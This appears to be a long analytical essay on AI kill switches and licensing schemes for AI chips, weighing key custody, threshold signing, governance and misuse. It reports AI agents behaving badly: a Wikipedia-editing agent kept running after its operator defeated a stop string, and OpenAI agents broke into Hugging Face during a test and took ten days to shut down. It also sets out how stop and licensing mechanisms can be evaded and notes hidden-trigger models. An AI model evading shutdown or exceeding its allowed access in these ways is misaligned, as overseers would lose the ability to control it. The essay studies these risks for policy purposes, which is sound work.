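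In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers found that an AI agent built on Claude was writing articles, which the site's rules forbid. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an editor used the string against the agent, which fell silent. About a week later the agent was active again on its own discussion page, and another editor tried the string without effect. An editor then found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo reported only that the kill switch had failed, which fits the second attempt.

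The halted agent also published an account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), reporting that the problem took twelve hours to trace because the stop looked like an ordinary fault. An AI agent's description of its own breakdown is weak evidence, but Frichette also notes that these refusals came with no explanation. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the behaviour so the string no longer worked.

Nobody broke into anything in this case, so it doesn't add to the record of breached mechanisms. The string was a testing aid that Anthropic had never restricted to particular users, and the harm was slight. The editors had good reason to want the agent gone, but no authority over its operator's software. Still, the operator apparently needed only about a week to disable a stop that had worked once, and the next person who tried to halt the agent couldn't. The editors had to rely on Wikipedia's own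 controls, and blocked the agent from editing even its discussion page.

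## Is a stop key easier to guard than a decryption key?

How hard a key is to guard depends mostly on how often someone has to use it. A few people could guard a stop key fairly well if they used it a few times a year on machines whose owners cooperated. An escrow key that thousands of police forces need is harder to guard. But an emergency may leave only minutes to use a stop key, which rules out some of the best precautions, and a key that signs running licences for every AI chip would be used more often than an escrow key.

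### Why it might be easier

Abelson and colleagues objected that escrow needs secret keys that are highly sensitive "yet perennially available", because police requests are routine. A key needed once in ten years can stay offline in a safe, and any unexpected use of it is a warning. Only stop keys reserved for rare emergencies have this advantage, and a company that quarantines misbehaving agents may use its stop credentials every week.

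A stop order is also simpler than a decryption request. Abelson and colleagues noted that simple requirements can have simple solutions, such as a door lock. A stop order needs little more than the machine's identity, an expiry time and a signature, and the machine sends nothing confidential back. An escrow agent has to find the right person's key, limit access to the right dates and deliver the result secretly. Much of this simplicity disappears when the stop is selective. The American bill would require several kinds of stop, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, and each needs its own code. A signature also cannot show that the emergency is real.

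Police use wiretaps in secret, which makes the software harder to test, whereas operators can rehearse a stop openly, as the British amendment would have required. A rehearsal could be as open as the ceremonies at which staff use the internet's root signing key. IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the key, links to the ceremonies' scripts, audit logs and photographs in its *DNSSEC Information*. But a full rehearsal of an AI stop would idle the whole fleet, which would cost the owner of the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example $300,000 an hour. The owner would be tempted to test only a few machines, which wouldn't show whether an order reached the rest.

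The best reason to think a stop key is easier to guard is that fewer people need it. A single office could hold a stop key, while the United States alone has more than 15,000 police agencies that might seek access to a decryption key. By the breach formula, the number of holders matters as much as how careful each one is. But nothing technical keeps that number small if more agencies or governments ask for their own stop keys.

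### What makes it harder

In 1997 the cryptographers thought a two-hour deadline was too short for an escrow agent to handle keys safely. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, and an emergency stop might allow less. If two hours is too short to fetch a key from a safe or gather several key holders, ten minutes is too.

The root key shows how slow good precautions can be. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a faulty safe lock prevented a ceremony planned for 12 February 2020. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling it out. Kim Davies, the ICANN vice president in charge, wrote that the repair had begun on the Friday, two days after the planned date. Two months later, the pandemic kept people from travelling to the next ceremony, so the staff who could attend produced signatures covering nine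 months instead of the usual three.

Neither delay interrupted the internet, because the root key's holders can sign material long before anyone needs it. Holders of a stop key can't do the same. Anyone who steals a halt order signed in advance can use it, so the order needs as much protection as the key, although losing an order that covers one site and expires soon would be less dangerous. If the machines need licences to run, issuing nine months of licences in advance means giving up the power to stop them for nine months.

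A stop order also has to reach the machine. Police with an escrow key already have the encrypted message, but an official with a stop key may not know where a smuggled chip is. Petrie chose a permission-to-run design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown might also block the order.

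Chips already in use are another gap in coverage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will remain outside any hardware scheme for a long transition. Suppose a rule requires the mechanism in every new chip, and total computing power doubles every year. After four years, the older chips would make up a sixteenth of the total if they all still worked, but they would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began.

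Repairs are slow even when they need no new hardware. For its second replacement of the root key, ICANN created the new key in 2024, switched to it on 11 October 2026, and won't revoke the old one until January 2027. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain-name registry, JPRS, the switch went as planned, but ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. A machine whose AI chips need licences would reject the new licences and halt if it missed such a change.

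### Splitting the key

Suppose that five people each hold a share of the stop key, that any three of them can issue an order, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their share to an intruder. Over ten years, the chance that a particular holder loses a share is

*q* = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

An intruder needs at least three shares. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. If the thefts are independent, the chance of misuse is

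10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵ ≈ 0.75%

A single holder would have a risk of about 10 per cent, so splitting the key cuts the risk to roughly a thirteenth.

The calculation assumes that a share stolen in the first year still works in the tenth. Cryptographers can divide the same key into new shares without changing the public key, which makes the old shares useless. If the holders did this every year and destroyed their old shares, an intruder would have to steal three shares in the same year, and the ten-year risk would fall to about 0.01 per cent. This method would work even for chips whose public key is fixed in their circuits.

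Requiring more holders to agree reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of delay. The last column below uses another illustrative assumption, that each holder has an 80 per cent chance of answering in time.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance of misuse in ten years | Chance that enough answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 74% |
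| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign does well in both columns. It is more likely to produce an order in time than relying on a single holder, who would answer only 80 per cent of the time. Urgency therefore doesn't rule out splitting a key, provided that the holders can sign from wherever they are. The root key's version, in which the holders travel to a guarded building, would be too slow.

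Splitting a key among several holders protects it less if they share a weakness. Suppose all five holders use the same signing software, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in it exposes every share at once. The ten-year risk rises from 0.75 to about 1.7 per cent. Replacing the shares every year would reduce it only to about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. In 2011, intruders stole the secret values behind the login tokens that many organisations used from the security company RSA. Five careful holders who all relied on those tokens would have shared that weakness. Holders who all trust the same source of information also share a weakness, because a convincing false report could persuade three honest people to sign.

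The root key's rules are meant to prevent this. Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*, it takes three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign, which helps run the root. These rules reduce the danger from collusion or a common employer, but the officers still depend on the same devices and buildings.

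Splitting a key among several holders can also make it unusable if one of them is missing. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts how this happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research in 2025. The association divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee permanently lost his share, so the association had to void the election. It then changed the requirement to two of three shares. The association could hold another vote, but if an emergency stop failed this way, there might be no second chance to use it.

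Regular practice helps reveal a lost key share before anyone needs it. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the root key's officers attend one or two ceremonies a year, and a separate group holds cards that can unlock a backup of the key after a catastrophe. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI. Ansari rates multi-party cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond.

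### Licences in firmware

The quickest way to put a stop into AI chips might be a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a permission-to-run scheme in which a regulator signs a small licence file for each chip. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that carries its own identity number, a higher serial number than any it has used before, and the regulator's valid signature.
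3. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip can check licences offline, so the owner of an isolated data centre could request them by email. The regulator stops a chip by declining to issue its next licence.

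That makes the stop slow, and engineering limits could make it slower. The chip has to record used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie thought an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence used one bit and the chip had 100 bits for a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A chip could then run for up to 18 days after the regulator decided to stop it, or longer if the owner had saved unused licences. Petrie suggested regulators could ask for proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issued more.

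The scheme has two keys to guard. A thief with the regulator's key could forge licences, so Petrie suggested requiring signatures from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators. But a bribed employee, or a thief with the manufacturer's firmware key, could write firmware that ignored licences, however many regulators shared the other key. The manufacturer already has to guard the firmware key, but the scheme gives thieves another reason to want it.

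Firmware is easier to repair than circuitry, but the repair only works if the owner installs it. Chips can block a return to older firmware, but they can't detect flaws in a newer version that the manufacturer has signed. Any owner who hasn't yet installed a later version can therefore still use a flawed release, and owners who want to escape the licences have the least reason to update. Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021, when it limited the usefulness of certain graphics cards for mining cryptocurrency and then released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit on some of them.

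Some of the parts needed for hardware-enforced licensing already exist. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip describes firmware checks and protection against reverting to older versions, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Ansari also describes a milder RAND proposal, in which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its performance instead of halting.

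Petrie acknowledged that someone with the chip in hand could attack the hardware, and hoped that doing so to thousands of chips would be too expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also supports chips that disable themselves when a licence expires or someone moves them without permission. It describes such features as "not intended to achieve perfect security", only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. By that standard, a few successful break-ins would not make the scheme a failure.

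### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single firmware check with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. It works only while it has a usage allowance, which each operation reduces by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. To top up the allowance, the chip's owner passes a random number from the block to the licence issuer, which signs it. The owner then returns the signed number to the block as the licence.

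Because the random number is different each time, an old licence cannot be reused. The chip also contains no secret to extract, since a public key can only check signatures. Petrie argues that the design reverses the usual rule of computer security, that an attacker needs to succeed only once, because the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

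At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of the blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Ansari worries less about physical attacks by governments than about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, because it would be in every chip of a production run.

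Thousands of identical blocks also share any flaw in their design. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none. One variant uses a secret that the block shares with the issuer. That protects against a mathematical breakthrough in public-key cryptography, but the issuer would have to keep a list of every chip's secrets, much like the list of token secrets that RSA lost.

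All this makes the chip hard to tamper with, but the licence issuer's key becomes much harder to guard. Petrie's example assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. (Petrie gives a five-year total of 36 trillion licences, but the assumptions multiply to 3.65 trillion.) A key in such constant use can't stay in a safe. The issuer could make licences last longer, but every change affects how quickly the stop works:

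| Each licence lasts | Signatures per second | Longest wait for a stop, and longest interruption that lawful users can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 million | 10 minutes |
| 12 hours | 23,000 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 1,700 | 7 days |

A fast stop means using the key very often and accepting that the system will fail soon after losing its connection. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, which would make the system more reliable but slower to stop.

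Splitting the key still helps, though less than the three-of-five calculation suggests. People can't review 23,000 requests a second, so each holder would need a server that automatically signed for every chip on an approved list. An intruder who could add a chip to those lists wouldn't need to steal a share. Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from any one theft.

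The design exists only on paper. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into widespread use.

### Slowing a chip instead of halting it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) proposed slowing AI down by restricting a chip's access to its own memory. One of their four controls shrinks a cache, a small store of data the chip needs often, and another adds a delay each time the chip uses the cache. The other two limit how much data the chip can move at once.

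Each control affects a particular stage of a language model's work. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the cache to an eighth of its capacity slowed the processing of a prompt by 80 per cent but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Multiplying the delay by eight slowed the writing of the answer but hardly affected the processing of the prompt. Slowing both stages therefore takes at least two controls.

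Ma and colleagues also tested the memory controls on six other programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, and most kept far more of their speed than the language model did. Switching off some of the chip's processing cores slowed nearly all the software alike. A hospital that shared a chip with a suspect AI model would probably prefer the memory controls.

They criticise a full shutdown as a single point of failure, but their own controls also need a trigger. It could come from a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding what AI models are doing, or from a trusted authority whose signed order the chip would verify. The second option still involves a stop key, or at least a slowing key, with the same problem of guarding it. A thief who used it to slow the example fleet by 80 per cent for two days would cost the owner about $11.5 million, against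 $14.4 million for a complete halt.

There is a stronger case that slowing reduces mistakes. An official who is unsure whether an alarm is genuine might slow a system and investigate, so the rules could let one person order a slowdown but require three of five to order a halt. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an A100, so nearly all the delay would come from people. But an AI system slowed to a fifth of its speed can still do an hour's work in five hours, or sooner if it can reach other chips.

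Like Petrie's blocks, these controls have never been built into a physical chip. But they reuse techniques already common in processors, which should make them cheaper to add.

### What theft means under each design

A stolen key does opposite kinds of harm under the two designs, and the other failures are reversed too:

| What goes wrong | Command-to-stop | Permission-to-run |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | The thief can halt lawful machines | The thief can license forbidden machines |
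| Every copy of the key is lost | Nobody can order a halt | Every machine halts once its licence runs out |
| Someone blocks the messages | Dangerous machines keep running | Lawful machines halt once their licences run out |

Nvidia's warning that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers fits the first column much better than the second. A stolen licensing key doesn't let anyone disable a hospital's computers. It mainly harms the regulator and everyone the regulator was trying to protect, roughly as Blaze's method harmed the Clipper scheme without exposing other users' calls.

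A stolen licensing key is easier to use in secret than a stolen stop key, and in this respect it resembles a stolen decryption key. A thief who uses a stop key to halt a data centre reveals the theft, whereas a thief who sells forged licences to smugglers might go unnoticed for years, because the chips check licences themselves and never report to the issuer. Inspectors who could find the chips might eventually discover that they were running without a genuine licence.

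Under permission-to-run, an attacker can still cause the harm that Nvidia fears by interrupting the licences that lawful machines need. This may be easier than stealing a well-guarded key, since flooding a server with traffic takes less skill. Splitting the key among several holders can even help the attacker. If three of five holders must sign every licence, disabling any three stops the supply. If four must sign, disabling two is enough. In general, when *k* of *n* holders must sign, a thief needs *k* shares to forge a licence and a saboteur has to disable *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block one, so requiring more signatures makes theft harder but sabotage easier.

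A government could combine the designs, using quick halt orders for data centres that cooperate and long licences to catch smuggled chips. It would then have two keys to guard. The halt key could stay offline or with a few holders, and each site could limit how much one order stopped. The licensing key would have to stay online, but if licences lasted weeks, its holders would have time to recover from an attack before lawful machines began to stop.

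## Who would be authorised to stop AI, and could they be trusted with it?

Few governments would accept a kill switch that another government could use on the AI chips in their hospitals or armed forces, and nobody has worked out in detail how several governments might share one. Guarding the key better doesn't solve this, because the company staff, officials and ministers who are entitled to use the switch can also misuse it.

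### One stop, many governments

Abelson and colleagues saw jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. They asked whether any single escrow agent could satisfy both the American and Chinese governments and, if so, whether one government's request would be enough or both would have to agree. The same questions arise for a stop key. If the United States could halt chips or models used all over the world, other governments could demand the same power, refuse the product, or build their own.

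China came close to refusing Nvidia's H20 when it summoned the company over a suspected kill switch in the chip. In Britain, the discussion is about building alternatives to foreign technology. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. Four days after the order, members of Parliament debated whether the government should have a "digital sovereignty" strategy to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers.

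Some of the loudest support comes from companies that would benefit. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warning that Britain is handing foreign powers and companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. It also cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American online services, in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services. The Commons debate in Westminster Brief has firmer evidence of dependence. Chi Onwurah cited the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. But another member asked what Britain could do about the prevalence of Taiwanese chips. A British cloud company using imported chips would still be exposed to a kill switch built into them.

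The jurisdiction problem is more serious for chips than for encryption because so few companies make advanced chips. Abelson and colleagues expected criminals to get round an American access rule by buying their software from a country that didn't cooperate, such as Russia, but chip buyers couldn't do that so easily. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the finer scales, and three companies dominated the most advanced production. A rule that bound those companies would cover nearly every new AI chip, wherever the buyer lived. Large data centres are also few, and nobody can hide one or move it quickly. Unlike an encryption rule, a chip rule could therefore work worldwide, which gives other governments more reason to resist it.

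They may not have to resist for long. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's own chip industry, and sketches two scenarios in which chip-making spreads enough to end this leverage, by about 2032 or about 2036. On-chip mechanisms that take six years or more to develop and deploy would, on the earlier date, arrive just as the power to impose them disappeared. Announcing a global kill switch would probably bring that date forward.

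In another respect, the problem is milder than in encryption, because a government can stop a data centre on its own soil by sending the police to cut the power. To read an encrypted message, it needs a key even if both correspondents are in its own capital. The British amendment relied on this kind of local authority, and every country could pass a similar law without anyone holding a global key. A global key would help only with machines abroad, where other governments would object most to its use.

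### Sharing the power between governments

Ansari's taxonomy grades the engineering of remote disablement as needing more research and its political feasibility as "speculative", the lowest grade, because chip-importing countries would resent the leverage. The grades are one researcher's reading of the published literature, not a survey of experts or governments. The political grade seems right, since Beijing objected to the mere suspicion of a kill switch.

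Many proposals for governing AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Its inspectors work with the consent of member states and can't shut down a reactor remotely. An international body with a global AI kill switch would have a power that governments never gave those inspectors.

The obvious answer is to require several governments to act together. Ansari found that people had proposed this as a concept but had "not designed [it] in detail". In one version, chips would need operating licences approved by all or a majority of a defined group of governments. Ansari compares such shared control to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

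That comparison breaks down for licences. Launching a missile takes a deliberate act, so requiring a second person makes a launch less likely. A chip that needs licences stops when governments do nothing, so each extra signature makes a stop more likely, just as it helps a saboteur who attacks a split key. With five governments, it works out like this:

| Signatures required | To stop chips by order | To stop chips by withholding licences |
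|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Three governments must agree | Three must refuse to sign |
| 4 of 5 | Four must agree | Two must refuse |
| 5 of 5 | All five must agree | One must refuse |

If every licence needs all five signatures, any one government can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures for a halt order instead would let each government protect its own chips from the other four, even when those chips are running the dangerous system. A simple majority avoids both problems, but three allies could then outvote the other two every time.

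Ansari thinks remote disablement suits an agreement between two rival states, provided that they hold the authority jointly. With only two members, a majority requires both, so the agreement must either let each state stop the other's chips or let each state block a stop. The first option would at least treat them equally, and fear of retaliation might restrain both, but one angry government could shut down both countries' AI.

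### Misuse by the people in charge

A power introduced for emergencies can be used for other purposes. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act unveiled it within days of OpenAI disclosing an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but the text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers much more than incidents of that size. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give orders after an AI system's unintended action killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, or after a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The definition of that scenario sets no minimum harm, so read literally it could cover an agent that strayed from its task without doing any damage.

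Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary thought likely to break the law or the service's own terms of use, grounds that have little to do with catastrophe. Each year the Secretary would revise the definitions of the companies and systems that the law covers, so a later Secretary could extend the law's reach a long way without asking Congress. Orders would have to be proportionate, and nothing in the bill suggests that its sponsors want it for censorship.

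Someone could also use a stop to hurt a competitor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and is working with the company on a common way to judge such findings, so there is no reason to suspect bad faith. But Amazon also develops its own models, and a less friendly competitor could use a similar report to get a rival's model stopped. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit in the report, and all eight could. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government stopped one company's product for something other companies' products could also do.

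A government can also use a stop as leverage, because a company whose best products are offline isn't in a strong position to refuse requests. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The company was already doing some of this work, and it didn't say that the department had demanded any of it.

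The last kind of misuse comes from a junior employee with the right login. Abelson and colleagues mention Telecom Italia, where insiders apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money. An employee who knew that a large AI service was about to be stopped could also make money by betting against the company's shares. Requiring several people to approve a stop order makes such misuse harder, but it doesn't help if the misuse is official policy and all of them approve.

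### The Pentagon's fear of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department worried that a company might stop the government's AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused on 26 February, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

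The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could disrupt a military operation it disapproved of by turning off access to Claude or sending a harmful update. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a court filing quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He wrote that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", that its staff couldn't log into a military system to disable the models, and that it could provide updates only with the government's approval.

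At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer didn't dispute that Anthropic couldn't alter a model already running on government systems, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. Judge Rita Lin wondered why questioning a contract should "lead to suspicion that they might build in a kill switch".

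Approving an update offers limited protection, because nobody can read an AI model line by line. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Testing would catch crude sabotage, but it might miss a model that behaved normally until it met a particular trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built models with hidden triggers that survived standard safety training. The sabotage the department feared was therefore technically possible, but that is true of every AI supplier, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had done anything of the kind.

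Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone less than two months after telling the appeals court that it had no kill switch for the Pentagon's models. That statement could still be true, because customers reached Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners ran, while the military had its copies of Claude inside government systems. Whoever runs the computers can stop the model, and ordinary customers of an AI service don't run them.

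Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts reached different conclusions about the department's conduct. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August Lin found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", while accepting that the department could choose its own suppliers. She noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains how the two cases fit together). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to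 use Claude was a security risk, which is different from finding that Anthropic could turn Claude off.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case even without a kill switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A contract clause can create that uncertainty just as a kill switch can. But the Pentagon could have removed the uncertainty by dropping the supplier. If Lin is right, it went further and used a national-security power to punish a company for disagreeing. A power to shut down the company's models would have allowed a harsher punishment.

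### The Norwegian buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them underground, where outside signals couldn't reach them. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, but it couldn't steer it remotely. The cameras weren't connected to the internet. The Dutch bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

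Ruter didn't report finding a purpose-built stop command, or any case of Yutong stopping a bus. Danish authorities, who later looked into Chinese buses in Denmark, knew of no such case either.

By June 2026, one member of Parliament had told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had "suddenly realised" that hundreds of Chinese buses "had kill switches", so their entire public transport networks could have been disabled. Ruter had tested one Chinese bus and inferred what its manufacturer might be able to do. The member described that possible capability as an actual device and attributed it to hundreds of buses.

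The underlying worry is still fair. If every bus of one model accepts updates from the same company, a single bad update might stop them all, whether the company sent it out of malice, under government orders, or by mistake. The Pentagon has the same fear about Claude. In both cases, the alarm came from the supplier's ordinary ability to send updates, which a law against kill switches wouldn't have removed.

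Ruter responded by planning stricter security requirements for new buses, firewalls to keep control local, and a delay on incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. It could also disconnect a bus by removing the SIM card.

### What safeguards can prevent

Courts can end an unlawful stop, but seldom quickly. Lin temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's designations on 26 March, about three weeks after Anthropic received notice, and the Washington court took until late September to decide on the other. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so at that pace even the faster court would have ruled after it was over. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that asked for reconsideration might wait seven days for an answer. Disobeying in the meantime could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million for the week, so most companies would obey the order and sue afterwards.

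The prospect of a hearing may still make officials more careful, especially if they have to present their evidence. The June letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected to this, although it supports giving government the power to block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts". Sobhan reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If a company quietly agrees to a request like this, there is no order for a court to review or cancel.

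Reports to a legislature make it harder to hide a stop or to repeat an abuse. The British amendment would have given the minister seven days to explain an order to Parliament. The American bill also requires a report, but it sets no deadline and has no provision for making the report public. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Under both measures, the official who ordered the stop writes the report afterwards. Such a report would do little to restrain a minister whose party has a comfortable majority and approves of the choice of target.

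A public log could work faster. Machines would accept a halt order only if it had already appeared in a record that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. The web has had something similar since the DigiNotar affair, and Chrome now rejects new website certificates that are missing from public logs. The log would expose a secret order within minutes, including one signed by an insider. It couldn't show whether the stated emergency was real, and it might reveal which companies own which chips.

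A log would work much better for orders than for licences. When a regulator lets a licence lapse, nobody signs anything, so there is nothing to log. Outsiders could notice the lapse only if regulators published every licence and its expiry date, and even then a deliberate refusal to renew might look like a paperwork delay. A log also doesn't help an owner who lacks the tools to read it, as Vodafone Greece did.

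If the power to stop AI had an expiry date, as Abelson and colleagues suggested for exceptional access, legislators would have to review how officials had used it. This is probably the best protection against officials gradually using the power for more purposes, though it does nothing about misuse before the expiry date.

Ruter and the Pentagon chose the safeguard that would prevent the most misuse, which is to let the owner inspect and refuse whatever the outsider sends. It suits a company that wants to stop its own agents and a customer that distrusts a supplier. It can't work when the stop is aimed at an unwilling owner, such as a smuggler or a reckless developer, because that owner would refuse it.

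## What risk remains if no kill switch is built?

The cryptographers compared a messaging service that had a back door with one that even its operator couldn't read. AI has no equivalent of the second service. An AI system's provider and whoever runs the data centre can already switch it off, so an intruder who breaks into either one's systems can cause a false stop even if nobody builds a kill switch. A formal stop is one that a law requires or a designer includes on purpose. Only the risk it would add therefore needs to be weighed against what people would lose by refusing to have one.

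### Stopping AI without a new switch

Most providers can suspend an account or end a session, since they at least have to deal with abuse and unpaid bills. Anthropic needed no special equipment to withdraw two models in June. OpenAI used similar powers a month later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff stopped the test the agents were taking, blocked anyone from restarting it, shut down the models and locked away their weights (the numbers that make up a model).

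According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff began stopping the test on 19 July. By 23 July they had reported every job using that family of models shut down, but they later identified another version and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI had complete control of its own machines, apparently because it didn't know everywhere the models were running.

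OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, job or task. This should be much faster than hunting for each job, as OpenAI's staff did, but it would also save an intruder that work. Even without the tool, the agents put one of OpenAI's internal services out of action on 4 July simply by using it too heavily.

In a data centre, the operator can cut the power or the network connection. Less obviously, a chip maker can stop its chips from running, because they accept new firmware if it carries the maker's signature, and that firmware can instruct them not to run.

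### Is an update key already a back door?

People argued about this power in February 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of the iPhone's software so that investigators could get into a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI could probably have written the software itself, but iPhones accept only updates signed with Apple's secret key.

In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, Ford (2016) argued that nearly all personal devices already have a "ready-made 'backdoor'". A government could demand a copy of the key a company uses to sign its software updates, as the United States demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, an email service. Or it could order the company to sign a harmful update and keep it secret.

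Ford proposed closing this back door by having devices refuse any update that a minimum number of independent witnesses, such as other companies, civil-liberties groups or foreign governments, had not also signed. The witnesses might not recognise a malicious update, but they would notice if two different updates had the same version number. A device could check their signatures offline, whereas an attacker could defeat a public log by keeping the device disconnected. That would suit AI chips in an isolated data centre, although Ford was writing about software and firmware in general.

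Rod Rosenstein, then US deputy attorney general, argued that manufacturers already used a form of key escrow to manage their updates, SecurityWeek reported. He and Ray Ozzie both reasoned that if manufacturers could guard that key, they could also guard one for the police.

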